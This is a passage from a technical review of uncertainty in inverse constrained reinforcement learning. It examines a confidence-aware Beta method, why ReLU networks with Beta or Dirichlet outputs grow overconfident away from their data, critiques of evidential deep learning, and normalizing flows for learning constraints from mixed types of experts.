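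Each round first updates the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, which maximizes reward under the current constraint, using 50 sampled trajectories to estimate the expected cost. The algorithm then updates the encoder and recomputes φ*. As printed, the algorithm bounds the expected value of φ* from above, which would penalize safe trajectories. The paper elsewhere defines the cost as 1 − φ, so the bound should presumably apply to 1 − φ*.

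Comparing every policy trajectory with every expert takes a lot of computation. The robot experiments averaged 80 hours on two data-centre GPUs, and Subramanian and colleagues say the method scales poorly to very large sets of demonstrations.

### Deciding whether to collect more

The method is also meant to show when there are too few demonstrations. The engineer chooses λ and a reward level δ, then trains a policy. If the policy's reward is below δ, the engineer collects more demonstrations and trains again. The reasoning is that with little data, the quantile is far below the mean, so the constraint is tight and the policy gets little reward, and that more data loosens the constraint until the policy reaches δ.

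The engineer therefore uses the policy's reward to judge whether more data is needed, but the reward can fall short for other reasons. The optimizer may have done badly, or the true constraint may make δ unreachable, in which case more demonstrations will not help. Passing the test wrongly is more dangerous than failing it wrongly. A constraint that is too loose lets the policy earn reward in forbidden places, so it passes sooner. The published experiments avoid this problem by counting reward only from trajectories without violations, but this requires the true constraint, which an engineer in the field does not have.

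### What the experiments measured

Subramanian and colleagues took their five robot tasks, two highway tasks and four baselines from the variational ICRL benchmark. The baselines were the classifier, the adversarial method, the point estimate and variational ICRL. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the robots' movements, twice the level at which methods in that benchmark began to fail. They repeated every experiment 50 times, compared with three or five seeds in the benchmark.

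| Experiment | Tasks | λ | Demonstrations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with all baselines | Five robots, two highway tasks | 70% | Hundreds | Below 30% in training on every robot except Pendulum |
| Number of demonstrations | Five robots | 80% | 100, 200, 300 | Below 20% by the end on every robot except Pendulum |
| Confidence level | Walker | 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 150 | Fell as λ rose |

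On the robot and highway tasks, the method generally had fewer violations and more reward than the baselines. The paper reports 56 significance tests on the trained policies, covering both measures, four baselines and seven tasks, and 50 of them gave p-values below 0.05. Five of the six exceptions were on Pendulum, including the comparison with variational ICRL on violation rate, where p was 0.084.

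Increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised reward, as intended, and in a separate test on Walker, higher values of δ required more demonstrations. Using up to 20,000 improved results only slightly over 300. Raising λ on Walker lowered both reward and violations, so an engineer can use it to trade reward for fewer violations.

These are good results for a method of training policies. Subramanian and colleagues also argue that a violation rate under 30% at λ = 70% means the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one 70% of the time. Whether this follows depends on what determines the width of the Beta distribution.

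### One quantile, two parameters

A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, but the likelihood depends on them only through φ*. Many pairs give the same φ*, so the demonstrations do not determine which pair is correct.

| Distribution | Feasible and infeasible counts | Mean | Standard deviation | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1) | 8 and 0 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.774 |
| Beta(162, 38) | 161 and 37 | 0.81 | 0.028 | 0.774 |

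A Beta distribution based on eight unanimous judgments and one based on 198 divided judgments give the same cost and the same likelihood at the confidence level used in training. With 200 demonstrations, the network can produce the first with average encoder outputs of 0.04 and 0, and the second with 0.805 and 0.185. The difference would matter to anyone who later read the trained network at λ = 50%, because the medians are 0.93 and 0.81.

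The confidence-aware objective has no KL penalty to determine the Beta's width. The network also does not take λ as an input, since each training run fixes one level. Training one network on several levels at once would not provide information about the width either. The likelihood depends on λ only through φ*, so it favours the same φ* at every level. This would push the Beta's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles towards the same value, shrinking the distribution towards a spike.

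The same argument does not explain why violations on Walker fell as λ rose. A network free to choose any φ* for any trajectory would reach the same φ* at 30% and at 90%, by moving the whole distribution upwards at the higher level. The constraint would then not depend on λ, and the method would reduce to the point estimate of Anwar and colleagues.

One explanation is that the counts are bounded. With N demonstrations, α and β both lie between 1 and N + 1, so the highest possible φ* is the quantile of Beta(N + 1, 1), which is (1 − λ)^(1/(N+1)). For the 150 demonstrations on Walker, this maximum is 0.998 at λ = 30% and 0.985 at λ = 90%. Even a trajectory identical to the experts' therefore has a cost of at least 0.002 at 30% and 0.015 at 90%, and the difference can matter when the budget is close to zero. The likelihood does not correct this difference because it cannot determine the overall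 scale of φ*. Subramanian and colleagues observe that high confidence makes the policy cautious from the start of training, which suggests that the initial weights also contribute.

The architecture therefore determines much of what the likelihood does not, and it makes the spread respond to the amount of data. The survey by Liu and colleagues presents this as a strength because the network produces higher α and β as demonstrations accumulate, which reduces epistemic uncertainty. This improves on the published objective of variational ICRL, whose best α and β do not change when the dataset doubles. The ceiling is also consistent with the results on very large datasets. At λ = 80% it rises from 0.984 with 100 demonstrations to 0.995 with 300, so 20,000 demonstrations can raise it only slightly further.

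But the number of demonstrations doesn't reliably indicate how much they reveal about a particular trajectory. In the earlier three-action example, ten choices of A left the exact posterior for the unrewarding C almost uniform. Under the confidence-aware objective, the likelihood is highest when φ* is as large as possible for A and as small as possible for both B and C. With ten demonstrations, these extremes are Beta(11, 1) for A and Beta(1, 11) for B and C. The best solution therefore gives C a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.08, even though the demonstrations provide almost no evidence about C.

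The gradient on C is weak, so training might leave its output near the starting point instead. If the untrained encoder outputs values around 0.5, as is common for outputs confined between 0 and 1, C starts at Beta(6, 6), with a standard deviation of 0.14. With 100 demonstrations it starts at Beta(51, 51), so the standard deviation is down to 0.05 before the network has learned anything. The exact posterior after 100 choices of A still has a standard deviation of 0.285.

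The encoder could avoid this by outputting two zeros whenever a trajectory resembles none of the experts'. This would give Beta(1, 1), whose 10% quantile of 0.1 would heavily penalize an unfamiliar trajectory without forbidding it. That would work well for the swamp that no expert had reason to visit. However, nothing in the loss rewards this output, and how the encoder behaves far from its training data is a general question about neural networks.

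### Do 90% constraints hold 90% of the time?

If each fitted Beta were the true posterior, φ(τ) would exceed φ*(τ) with probability λ for any single trajectory. The probability that the whole constraint is strict enough could be lower. For example, if λ is 90% and errors are independent across ten trajectories, the chance that all ten bounds hold is about 35%.

The violation rate depends on where the policy goes as well as on how accurate the learned constraint is. Suppose the true limit is x ≥ −3 and the method learns x ≥ −3.2. A policy that goes to −3.1 in every run would violate the true limit every time, although the learned constraint is nearly right. A constraint that is too loose only where the policy never goes can have a violation rate of zero. The comparison on Walker is also a lenient test. Neither the point estimate nor variational ICRL has a confidence setting, yet in the original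 benchmark, without the added noise, the point estimate's violation rate of 19% would satisfy the limits for λ = 30%, 50% and 70%, and variational ICRL's 7% would also satisfy the limit for 90%.

The paper's most direct check is whether the predictions are calibrated, so that about 80% of trajectories given a feasibility of 0.8 are feasible. For each robot, Subramanian and colleagues simulated 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories, sorted them into five bins by predicted feasibility, and averaged the gap between prediction and outcome. With 150 demonstrations and λ = 70%, their method had a smaller gap than variational ICRL on four robots and a similar one on Pendulum.

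This check includes trajectories outside the demonstrated region, because the experts never produced an infeasible one. But the paper doesn't explain how the simulator generated the trajectories, so they may all pass through places that the learner's policy visited during training. The check also uses one number per trajectory, so Beta(9, 1) and Beta(162, 38) would score the same if that number is the quantile. A lower quantile also ought to look miscalibrated, because it is meant to be below the best estimate.

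The paper does not test, in any part of the state space, whether constraints stated at 90% confidence hold 90% of the time. It also states that its method cannot guarantee a policy that obeys the true constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) cautiously describes confidence-aware methods as seeking constraints that are strict enough with high probability. Its own method avoids the calibration problem because it infers no explicit constraint.

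The simulated tasks would allow a proper test. One could draw many fresh sets of demonstrations, train at λ = 90% on each, and count how often the learned constraint rejects all of a fixed set of truly infeasible trajectories. Some of these trajectories should pass through places that neither the experts nor the policy reached.

Checking a confidence level outside a simulator requires examples of failure. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled examples, to decide when a robot carrying a bottle should switch to a backup controller. The calibration data include runs that ended in a spill. If new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, the method covers the correct label at least 90% of the time, however good or bad the underlying model is. Expert demonstrations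 contain no spills, and even if they did, the guarantee would apply only to situations like those in the calibration data. A 90% claim about the swamp would therefore require labelled trajectories through it.

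## Why Beta and Dirichlet outputs grow too certain away from the data

A cost network with Beta outputs produces a distribution for every state and action, including those that neither the experts nor the learner ever reached. In variational ICRL, the likelihood and the penalty barely constrain the distribution there, so its width depends on how the network extrapolates, and a common type of network extrapolates towards certainty. Separately, treating the feasibility of each state-action pair as independent of the others can make a whole trajectory look far less uncertain than it is.

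The derivations below show how both faults arise. Most of the experimental evidence comes from evidential deep learning, a branch of classification research whose networks also have Beta and Dirichlet outputs.

### Following a ray out of the data

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, every output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that any ray from the origin eventually enters one region and stays in it, so from there on each output changes at a constant rate along the ray.

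Let t be the distance along such a ray. Far enough out, the cost network's two outputs before the softplus are a₁t + b₁ and a₂t + b₂. Softplus leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns a very negative number x into about eˣ. The variance of the Beta distribution is αβ/((α + β)²(α + β + 1)), and the signs of the slopes a₁ and a₂ determine how this variance changes as t grows.

If both slopes are positive, α is about a₁t and β is about a₂t. As t grows, the mean approaches a₁/(a₁ + a₂) and the variance shrinks as about a₁a₂/((a₁ + a₂)³t).

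If a₁ is positive and a₂ negative, α grows and β shrinks exponentially. The variance is then about β/α², which also falls exponentially, and the mean tends to 1. If the signs are reversed, the mean tends to 0.

If both slopes are negative but unequal, α and β both tend to 0, so α + β + 1 tends to 1 and the variance approaches m(1 − m). The mean m is about 1/(1 + exp[(a₂ − a₁)t + b₂ − b₁]), which tends to 1 if a₁ > a₂ and to 0 if a₁ < a₂, so the variance tends to 0 in both cases.

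| Slopes a₁ and a₂ (offsets 0) | Standard deviation at t = 1 | At t = 10 | At t = 100 | Mean in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 1 and −0.5 | 0.26 | 0.008 | about 10⁻¹³ | 1 |
| −0.5 and −1 | 0.37 | 0.08 | about 10⁻¹¹ | 1 |

A correct posterior for the swamp would have a standard deviation close to 0.29 at any distance. In the first row, the network's output at t = 100 is Beta(100, 50), which is as certain as a posterior based on about 150 observations of the swamp, although the data contain none.

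In the last row, t = 10, the pseudo-count α + β is only 0.007. A user who treats the pseudo-count as the amount of evidence would conclude that the network has almost none, even though the standard deviation suggests that the action is almost certainly allowed.

The variance avoids this limit only if both slopes are zero, or if they are negative and exactly equal. Hein and colleagues exclude a similar case in their main theorem, which shows that the probability an ordinary ReLU classifier gives to some class tends to 1 in almost every direction. They find it hard to imagine that case occurring in a normally trained network.

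The Beta result is derived mathematically rather than measured on trained constraint networks. It gives a limit but not the distance at which the output becomes certain, since halving both slopes doubles that distance. It also doesn't cover gaps within the data, such as a swamp between two busy roads. A direct test would be to take a trained cost network, move one input steadily outwards and record α and β.

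### Bounded inputs and other ways out

Some networks use saturating units such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Far along a ray, the outputs of these units level off, so α and β approach constants. The variance then approaches a positive constant instead of zero, but training does not set that constant. It could be the variance of Beta(1, 1) or of the much narrower Beta(100, 100).

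Clipping the inputs, which reinforcement-learning code often does after rescaling them, has a similar effect. With a cut-off at 10, the standard deviation in the table's first row could not fall below 0.12 along the clipped input, and the network would give the same output for every state beyond the cut-off. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. A robot's x-position has no natural limit, so whether the problem arises depends on how the code prepares the inputs.

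The confidence-aware method of Subramanian and colleagues bounds α and β. With 150 demonstrations, if its encoder's outputs saturated at 0 or 1 far from the data, the result would be Beta(151, 1), Beta(1, 151), Beta(151, 151) or Beta(1, 1). Only Beta(1, 1), which is uniform, represents ignorance.

Another small change is to add 1 to each parameter. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, computes Dirichlet parameters as eʰ + 1, where h is the network's output. When both slopes are negative, the parameters tend to 1 and the distribution becomes uniform, as it should. The other cases get worse, because the exponential grows much faster than softplus. With slopes of 1 and 0.5, the standard deviation at t = 10 is 0.0005, instead of the 0.12 that softplus gives.

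A different architecture can remove the fault. Radial basis function networks have units that respond only near stored training points, and Hein and colleagues proved that the class probabilities of these networks become almost equal far from the data. In a cost network of this kind, both outputs would approach 0 and the distribution would approach Beta(0.69, 0.69), which has a standard deviation of 0.32. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds a class that comes to dominate the original ones as inputs move away from the data. Other methods tie the pseudo-count to an estimate of the data density in a region.

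Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to give equal probability to every class on images of random noise. Training on noise alone left confidence high on images close to the noise, so they searched around each noise image for the image on which the network was most confident and trained on that. This also lowered confidence on unrelated image datasets.

Variational ICRL could use this idea by adding penalty terms at randomly chosen state-action pairs, since its published penalty covers only pairs in the dataset. However, the simulated Ant in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues has 113 state variables and eight action variables, and random points would leave most of that space uncovered.

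### Fitting each feasibility separately

Variational ICRL gives each state-action pair its own Beta distribution and samples each one independently, so its approximate posterior is factorized. If two quantities are dependent in the true posterior, the best factorized fit can be too narrow for each of them, as a Gaussian example shows.

Suppose the posterior p over two quantities is Gaussian, with variance σ² for each and correlation ρ between them. The approximation q is a product of two Gaussians with the correct means and with variances v₁ and v₂. Its divergence from the posterior is

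KL(q ‖ p) = ½[(v₁ + v₂)/(σ²(1 − ρ²)) − log v₁ − log v₂] + constant.

The correlation enters only through the factor 1 − ρ², because the cross term averages to zero when the two quantities are independent under q. Setting the derivative with respect to v₁ to zero gives

v₁ = σ²(1 − ρ²).

With a correlation of 0.9, the fitted standard deviation is 44% of the correct one, and with 0.99 it is 14%. The fitted variance is the uncertainty that would remain about one quantity if the other were known, but the other is unknown too. This happens because the divergence KL(q ‖ p) heavily penalizes q for putting probability where p has almost none. A strongly correlated p is a thin diagonal ridge, so q has to shrink to fit inside it. Minimizing the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), would recover the correct σ², but it requires intractable averages under the posterior.

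How much this matters in variational ICRL depends on what links the feasibilities. The prior treats them as independent, so only the likelihood can link them, and it does so for the steps of a route that experts avoid despite its higher reward. Suppose an expert chooses ten times between action A, with reward 0, and a two-step route with total reward 2, and always picks A. If the two steps have feasibilities x and y with uniform priors, the posterior is proportional to (1 + 7.389xy)⁻¹⁰. The route is probably blocked, but we can't tell from the expert's choices where.

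Integrating this posterior gives each step a mean feasibility of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.25, with a correlation of −0.49 between the steps. By the Gaussian formula, a correlation of that size would narrow each standard deviation by only about 13%. Ignoring the correlation causes a larger error in xy, the feasibility of the whole route. The exact posterior mean of xy is 0.013, but independent draws with the correct mean for each step give 0.043, more than three times as high.

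### A hundred uncertain steps

In the swamp, the likelihood provides almost no links, and with an independent prior even the exact posterior would treat neighbouring patches as unrelated. The fault is then in the prior. If a trajectory has n steps, each with a cost whose standard deviation is σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two of these costs, the standard deviation of the total is

σ√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

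If the cost of each of 100 steps has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total cost has a standard deviation of 1 when the step costs are independent and 10 when they are fully correlated. A correlation of 0.1 between every pair of step costs raises the total's standard deviation to 3.3.

Suppose the cost of each step follows Beta(3, 12), which has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected total over 100 steps is 20. The probability that the total exceeds 25 is roughly one in a million if the costs are independent, but 28% if all 100 steps share one unknown cost.

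Narrow fits and independent draws can also combine to understate uncertainty. For example, if 100 costs have a Gaussian posterior with a standard deviation of 0.1 each and a correlation of 0.5 between any two, the factorized fit reduces each standard deviation to 0.071. Treating the fitted costs as independent then gives their total a standard deviation of 0.71, when the correct value is 7.1.

The policy constraint in variational ICRL uses the expected total, which is 20 in both versions of the Beta example, so this error does not affect the constraint. The error matters to anyone who relies on the spread, for instance to keep the chance of a high total below 5%. Subramanian and colleagues avoid it by attaching one Beta distribution to the whole trajectory. Methods that draw an entire cost function at a time can also preserve the links between steps.

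### The same outputs in classification

Evidential deep learning trains a network on labelled examples to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities, or of a Beta distribution if there are two classes. Users interpret the width of this distribution as epistemic uncertainty. The approach is popular because it needs only one network, run once per input.

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) considers the simplest possible data, repeated tosses of one coin. The probability of heads, θ, is unknown, and the network outputs a distribution Q over it. The training loss for each toss is the usual loss for θ, averaged over Q. For the standard losses, this average is never lower than the loss at the mean of Q. The best Q is therefore a point mass at the observed frequency of heads, however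 many tosses there are. The paper's first theorem proves this for a broad class of losses.

Practitioners prevent this collapse with a penalty, λ times the KL divergence of Q from a prior. Bengs and colleagues require the resulting uncertainty to fall as data accumulate and to vanish in the limit. They show that it does not vanish if λ is too large (their second theorem) and that Q is already a point mass if λ is too small (their third).

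Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, reject both proofs, because they set the entropy of a point mass to 0 when it is actually minus infinity. Once corrected, the third theorem no longer holds, since any positive penalty makes a point mass infinitely costly. The conclusion of the second survives in a stronger form. Shen and colleagues show that with the logarithmic loss, training steers the network towards

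Dirichlet(α₀ + η/λ),

where α₀ contains the prior's parameters and η the true class probabilities. The size of the dataset does not appear in this expression. Suppose an input belongs to one of two classes with a probability of 0.9, the prior is uniform and λ is 0.1. The target is then Beta(10, 2), with a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.10, whether there are a hundred training examples or a billion. With λ at 0.01, it is Beta(91, 11), with a standard deviation of 0.03. The engineer chooses the width by choosing λ.

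Shen and colleagues confirmed this on real data by training on samples of different sizes. More data improved accuracy but barely changed the estimated epistemic uncertainty.

The simulation by Bengs and colleagues seems to contradict this. They measured the entropy of the best Q on a scale from 0 for a point mass to 9.97 for a uniform distribution. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the entropy fell from 7.4 after ten tosses to 1.6 after 100,000. This is probably because the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole dataset, whereas the published loss counts it at every toss. A single penalty would make Q roughly normal, with variance λ/(2N) after N tosses. For λ/N of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, this gives entropies of 8.19, 6.53 and 4.87, which closely match the published values. If the simulation did count the penalty once, its results show that uncertainty then shrinks with data, as in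 ordinary Bayesian inference.

### A test with half the inputs missing

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) compares an evidential network's uncertainty estimates with a reference distribution that the network should reproduce. The reference is the distribution of predictions at a given input that would result from collecting many fresh datasets of the same size and training an ordinary network on each.

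Their theorems distinguish two kinds of loss. If training first averages the prediction over the Beta or Dirichlet distribution and then computes the loss, many distributions fit equally well, because only the mean matters. If it computes the loss for each draw and then averages the losses, a point mass is among the best solutions. For losses with a penalty, their third theorem shows that for any source of data there is some λ and some input for which the output differs from the reference. This leaves open whether a well-chosen λ would work.

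The experiment by Jürgens and colleagues provides better evidence on that question. They trained a network with two hidden layers and Beta outputs to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a single number x. The training sets had 100, 500 and 1,000 examples with x between 0 and 0.5, while the evaluation ran from 0 to 1, so half of the evaluation range contained no training data. They estimated the reference from 100 resampled datasets.

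Without a penalty, the loss averaged over draws gave intervals close to a point mass. α and β were still growing at the end of a longer run of 15,000 passes through the data. An entropy penalty with λ = 0.01 widened the intervals, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. Values of λ between 0 and 0.5 all left a fairly large gap between the intervals and the reference, both inside and outside the training range.

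This is the closest published analogue to a Beta cost network in an unvisited region, although the task is much simpler and has labels. The reference is also limited, because retrained networks might all extrapolate in the same wrong way and so agree in regions where none of them had training data. Jürgens and colleagues do not regard the reference as the true epistemic uncertainty.

### What the defenders concede

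Evidential networks are often good at detecting unusual inputs, which is one reason they are popular. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detection needs only a ranking. A network that gives unfamiliar images wider distributions than familiar ones can separate the two even when every width is wrong. Shen and colleagues found that detection on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, improved as they reduced λ from 0.1 to 0.0001. A smaller λ gives familiar images very large pseudo-counts, which helps the ranking but makes the widths an even less meaningful measure of evidence.

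*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers the fullest defence, showing that the usual training loss corresponds to a form of Bayesian updating in which each observation has an adjustable weight. The network's output is then a prior plus a learned amount of evidence, so the distribution returns to the prior when the evidence is zero.

This defence gives the method a coherent interpretation, but the main criticism still holds. The defence takes the network's weights as known and interprets the width as uncertainty about the class probabilities at one input, and this width does not vanish with unlimited data. It also does not ensure that the learned evidence is zero at unfamiliar inputs, where the ray derivation predicts too much certainty.

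*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of items from users' clicks, accepts the criticism but still uses evidential learning as a heuristic. It relies on an entropy penalty and early stopping to prevent collapse to a point. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) argues that methods of this kind lack principled foundations and derives an alternative from possibility theory, a separate mathematical account of incomplete knowledge.

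*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test called epistemic calibration, but it cannot show whether a narrow Beta distribution in the swamp is justified. Among all inputs that receive the same Beta distribution, the test requires the distribution's variance to equal the average squared distance between draws from it and the true share of positive outcomes. That average always equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean, so a distribution passes whenever its mean is correct, however wide it is. For a fair coin, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) both pass. The test can still find errors in the mean that ordinary calibration averages away.

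### What applies to the ICRL likelihood

The ray derivation uses only the architecture and the inputs, so it applies to any ReLU cost network with softplus Beta outputs, whatever its training loss. Applying the results about losses to ICRL takes more care because ICRL has no labels.

Without a penalty, Variational ICRL is prone to the same collapse. It maximizes the average log-likelihood over draws of φ, which can't exceed the log-likelihood of the most likely constraint. A point mass at that constraint is therefore always among the best solutions when nothing else restrains the distribution. The published penalty leaves out unvisited pairs, so at those pairs the objective favours the same false certainty as for action C in the three-action example.

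The formula of Shen and colleagues carries over only in part. In classification, an "infeasible" label would contribute log(1 − φ) to the likelihood. In ICRL, the learner's visits to a pair lower its φ through the normalizing term Z, and this effect fades as the policy stops visiting it. The formula holds approximately for pairs that only experts visit, where Z has little influence. With a uniform prior, λ = 1 and a label that is always "feasible", its target is Beta(2, 1). Variational ICRL's published objective gives the same target for such a pair, regardless of the number of visits.

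This also suggests that Beta cost networks may be worse than evidential classifiers at flagging unfamiliar inputs. With λ = 0.0001 and ten classes, an evidential classifier's target pseudo-count is 10,010 for a familiar image, compared with 10 for the prior. In variational ICRL's objective, the pseudo-count is 3 for a pair that experts visited a thousand times and 2 for a uniform prior. These give standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.29, so even a network that returned exactly to the prior in the swamp would be only slightly less certain there. A different penalty weight could increase the contrast, but the engineer would again be choosing the width.

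The confidence-aware objective uses a single quantile, which does not determine the distribution's width. So it more closely resembles the losses that Jürgens and colleagues criticize for using only the mean.

Shen and colleagues attribute the faults of evidential learning to its use of a single network with fixed weights. They instead train many networks on random subsets of the data, then train one more to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This made the stated uncertainty respond properly to the amount of data and gave some of the best detection results, but it required more computation. In ICRL, each of those networks would need its own policy and training loop. Because the demonstrations don't include the swamp, no random subset of them would either, so the spread there would depend on whether separately trained networks happen to extrapolate differently.

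## Normalizing flows as density models of demonstrations

A Beta cost network can become too certain far from its data partly because nothing in it measures how much data lay nearby. A normalizing flow can provide that measurement. It is an invertible neural network that turns simple random noise into realistic data, and because it also runs backwards, it gives an exact probability density for any point. (Generative flow networks share only the word "flow" with it.)

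In constraint learning, researchers have so far used flows to tell apart several kinds of expert in one set of demonstrations. A flow could address uncertainty about the constraint more directly if it modeled a distribution over the cost network's weights, or if its density set the pseudo-count of a Beta distribution.

### From noise to a density

Suppose u is a vector of standard normal noise and the flow computes x = f(u). The density of x is then

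p(x) = p_u(f⁻¹(x)) · |det ∂f⁻¹/∂x|.

The first factor is the density of the noise that would produce x. The second corrects for stretching. If f spreads a small patch of noise over ten times the volume, the density there falls to a tenth. For an arbitrary transformation, the computation needed for the determinant grows with the cube of the number of variables, so designers choose transformations whose determinant is easy to compute.

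Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray (2017), in *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation*, take the variables in a fixed order. Each variable is normal given the earlier ones, and a network computes its mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ from x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁:

xᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢuᵢ, so uᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ.

Since uᵢ does not depend on any later variable, the Jacobian is triangular, and its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries 1/σᵢ. The density is therefore the product of N(uᵢ)/σᵢ over all variables, where N is the standard normal density.

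Suppose a car's speed has a mean of 30 metres per second and a standard deviation of 4, and its gap to the car ahead has a mean of 1.5 times the speed and a standard deviation of 10 metres. A car at 34 metres per second with a gap of 41 metres has noise values of 1 and −1, and its density is e⁻¹/(2π · 40), or about 0.0015. At the same speed with a gap of 11 metres, the second noise value is −4 and the density is about 1,800 times lower.

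"Masked" means that some of the network's connections are set to zero, so that each output depends only on earlier variables. This lets the network compute every μᵢ and σᵢ in one pass. Generating a new sample takes one pass per variable, but estimating density does not require sampling.

How well a single layer fits a density can depend on the order of the variables. Papamakarios and colleagues give a curved density in two variables that one layer fits perfectly in one order and badly in the other. They address this by stacking layers, so that each layer models the noise of the one before it. Five layers learned the curved density in the bad order. Feeding a label, such as the type of driver, into every layer makes the density depend on that label.

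### Sorting experts by type

Trucks need a longer gap than cars, so no single distance rule fits recordings that mix the two. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2023) learns a separate constraint for each type of expert, without labels for who produced which trajectory. The user sets the number of types in advance.

In each round, the learner generates trajectories with one policy per type and trains a masked autoregressive flow on them, conditioned on the type, to estimate p(s,a|k), the density of state-action pairs under type k. The algorithm then assigns each expert trajectory to the type with the highest sum of log p(s,a|k) over the trajectory's steps. The constraint update uses the usual ICRL gradient, but compares expert trajectories assigned to type k only with nominal trajectories of type k, so it learns a feasibility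 function φ(s,a|k) for each type.

Finally, the algorithm trains each policy to maximize reward under its own constraint, plus a bonus that keeps the types distinct. From each trajectory, it picks the state-action pair that best distinguishes the trajectory's type, meaning the pair has high density under that type and low density under the others. A policy receives the bonus for visiting pairs that resemble the ones picked for its type.

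The published algorithm trains the flow on the learner's trajectories and uses it only to sort the experts' trajectories, so the flow describes the demonstrations well only once the policies have learned to imitate them.

The approach relies on a theorem that no two policies share an occupancy measure, which is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. An accurate density can therefore distinguish any two types that behave differently, but not types whose rules differ only about a place where neither wants to go. For example, if the swamp were closed to trucks and open to cars, both would still drive past it, so their demonstrations would not show the difference in rules.

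Qiao and colleagues tested the method on 7-by-7 grids and on four simulated robots. Each robot task mixes two types with opposite limits. These limits are at x = −3 and x = 3 for Half-Cheetah and Ant, and much closer together for the other two robots. The table gives violation rates for the first and second type, from 100 test runs and three random seeds.

| Robot | One shared constraint (point estimate) | Types from a step-by-step classifier | Types from the flow, without the contrastive bonus | Full method |
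|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% / 50% | 25% / 93% | 33% / 34% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 34% / 37% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 73% / 100% | 71% / 34% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 52% / 50% | 31% / 25% |

The full method also achieved higher feasible reward than the shared constraint for seven of the eight robot types. On Ant, the second type's reward rose from about 3,300 to 21,700. But a single constraint is at a disadvantage when the two types have opposite limits, so the two middle columns are a better test of the flow itself. Averaged over types, sorting by flow density gave fewer violations than the classifier on three robots and about the same on Walker. The full method's results on Swimmer and Walker are still poor, and with three seeds their standard deviations are around 20 percentage points.

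On the grids, the full method's violation rate was at most 10% for every type. The method also worked when the user preset one type too many. When the user preset two types but there were three, one type received the wrong constraint and the violation rate was 33%. Methods that infer several reward functions from mixed demonstrations have the same difficulty. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) note in *CoMI-IRL* that recent deep generative versions typically need the true number of behaviour types in advance.

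Qiao and colleagues tested recovery from early mistakes by assigning the wrong type to 20% of the expert trajectories in the first round. Final performance barely changed, but the test is lenient because the algorithm sorts the trajectories again in every round. In a preliminary study on the German highway recordings, one type of car kept a gap of at least 20 metres and the other at least 40. The learned policies kept gaps above 20 metres and mostly above 40.

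### A distribution over experts

With equal prior weight on every type, the flow gives a probability that type k produced a trajectory τ:

p(k|τ) = ∏ p(s,a|k) / Σₖ′ ∏ p(s,a|k′),

where each product runs over the steps of τ. This describes uncertainty about who was driving. The algorithm then drops even this uncertainty by choosing the likeliest type, and it fits a single φ(s,a|k) for each. For a truck in the swamp, the result is one number with no width.

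The spread of constraints across types also can't be used as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If half the drivers keep 20 metres and half keep 40, more recordings make both estimates more precise but don't shrink the gap between them. Conversely, the method may assign the swamp the same feasibility for two types that both avoided it, so the spread there is zero even if both values are wrong. Splitting the data also leaves fewer demonstrations for each constraint, which should widen the posterior over each one, but the method doesn't compute a posterior.

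The probabilities p(k|τ) are probably too extreme as well, because multiplying the densities treats the steps of a trajectory as independent. Consecutive states of a robot are nearly identical, so 1,000 steps contain far less evidence than 1,000 independent observations. Yet if one type has an average advantage of 0.02 in log density per step, the odds in its favour after 1,000 steps are e²⁰, or nearly 500 million to one.

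This method also assumes that the experts differ in their constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also groups unlabelled trajectories, but gives all experts the same hard constraints and lets their reward weights vary. A driver who keeps a distance of 40 metres may be following a stricter rule or be in less of a hurry. The two methods would explain the same recording differently, and neither gives a probability that the other explanation is right.

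### A flow over the weights of a cost network

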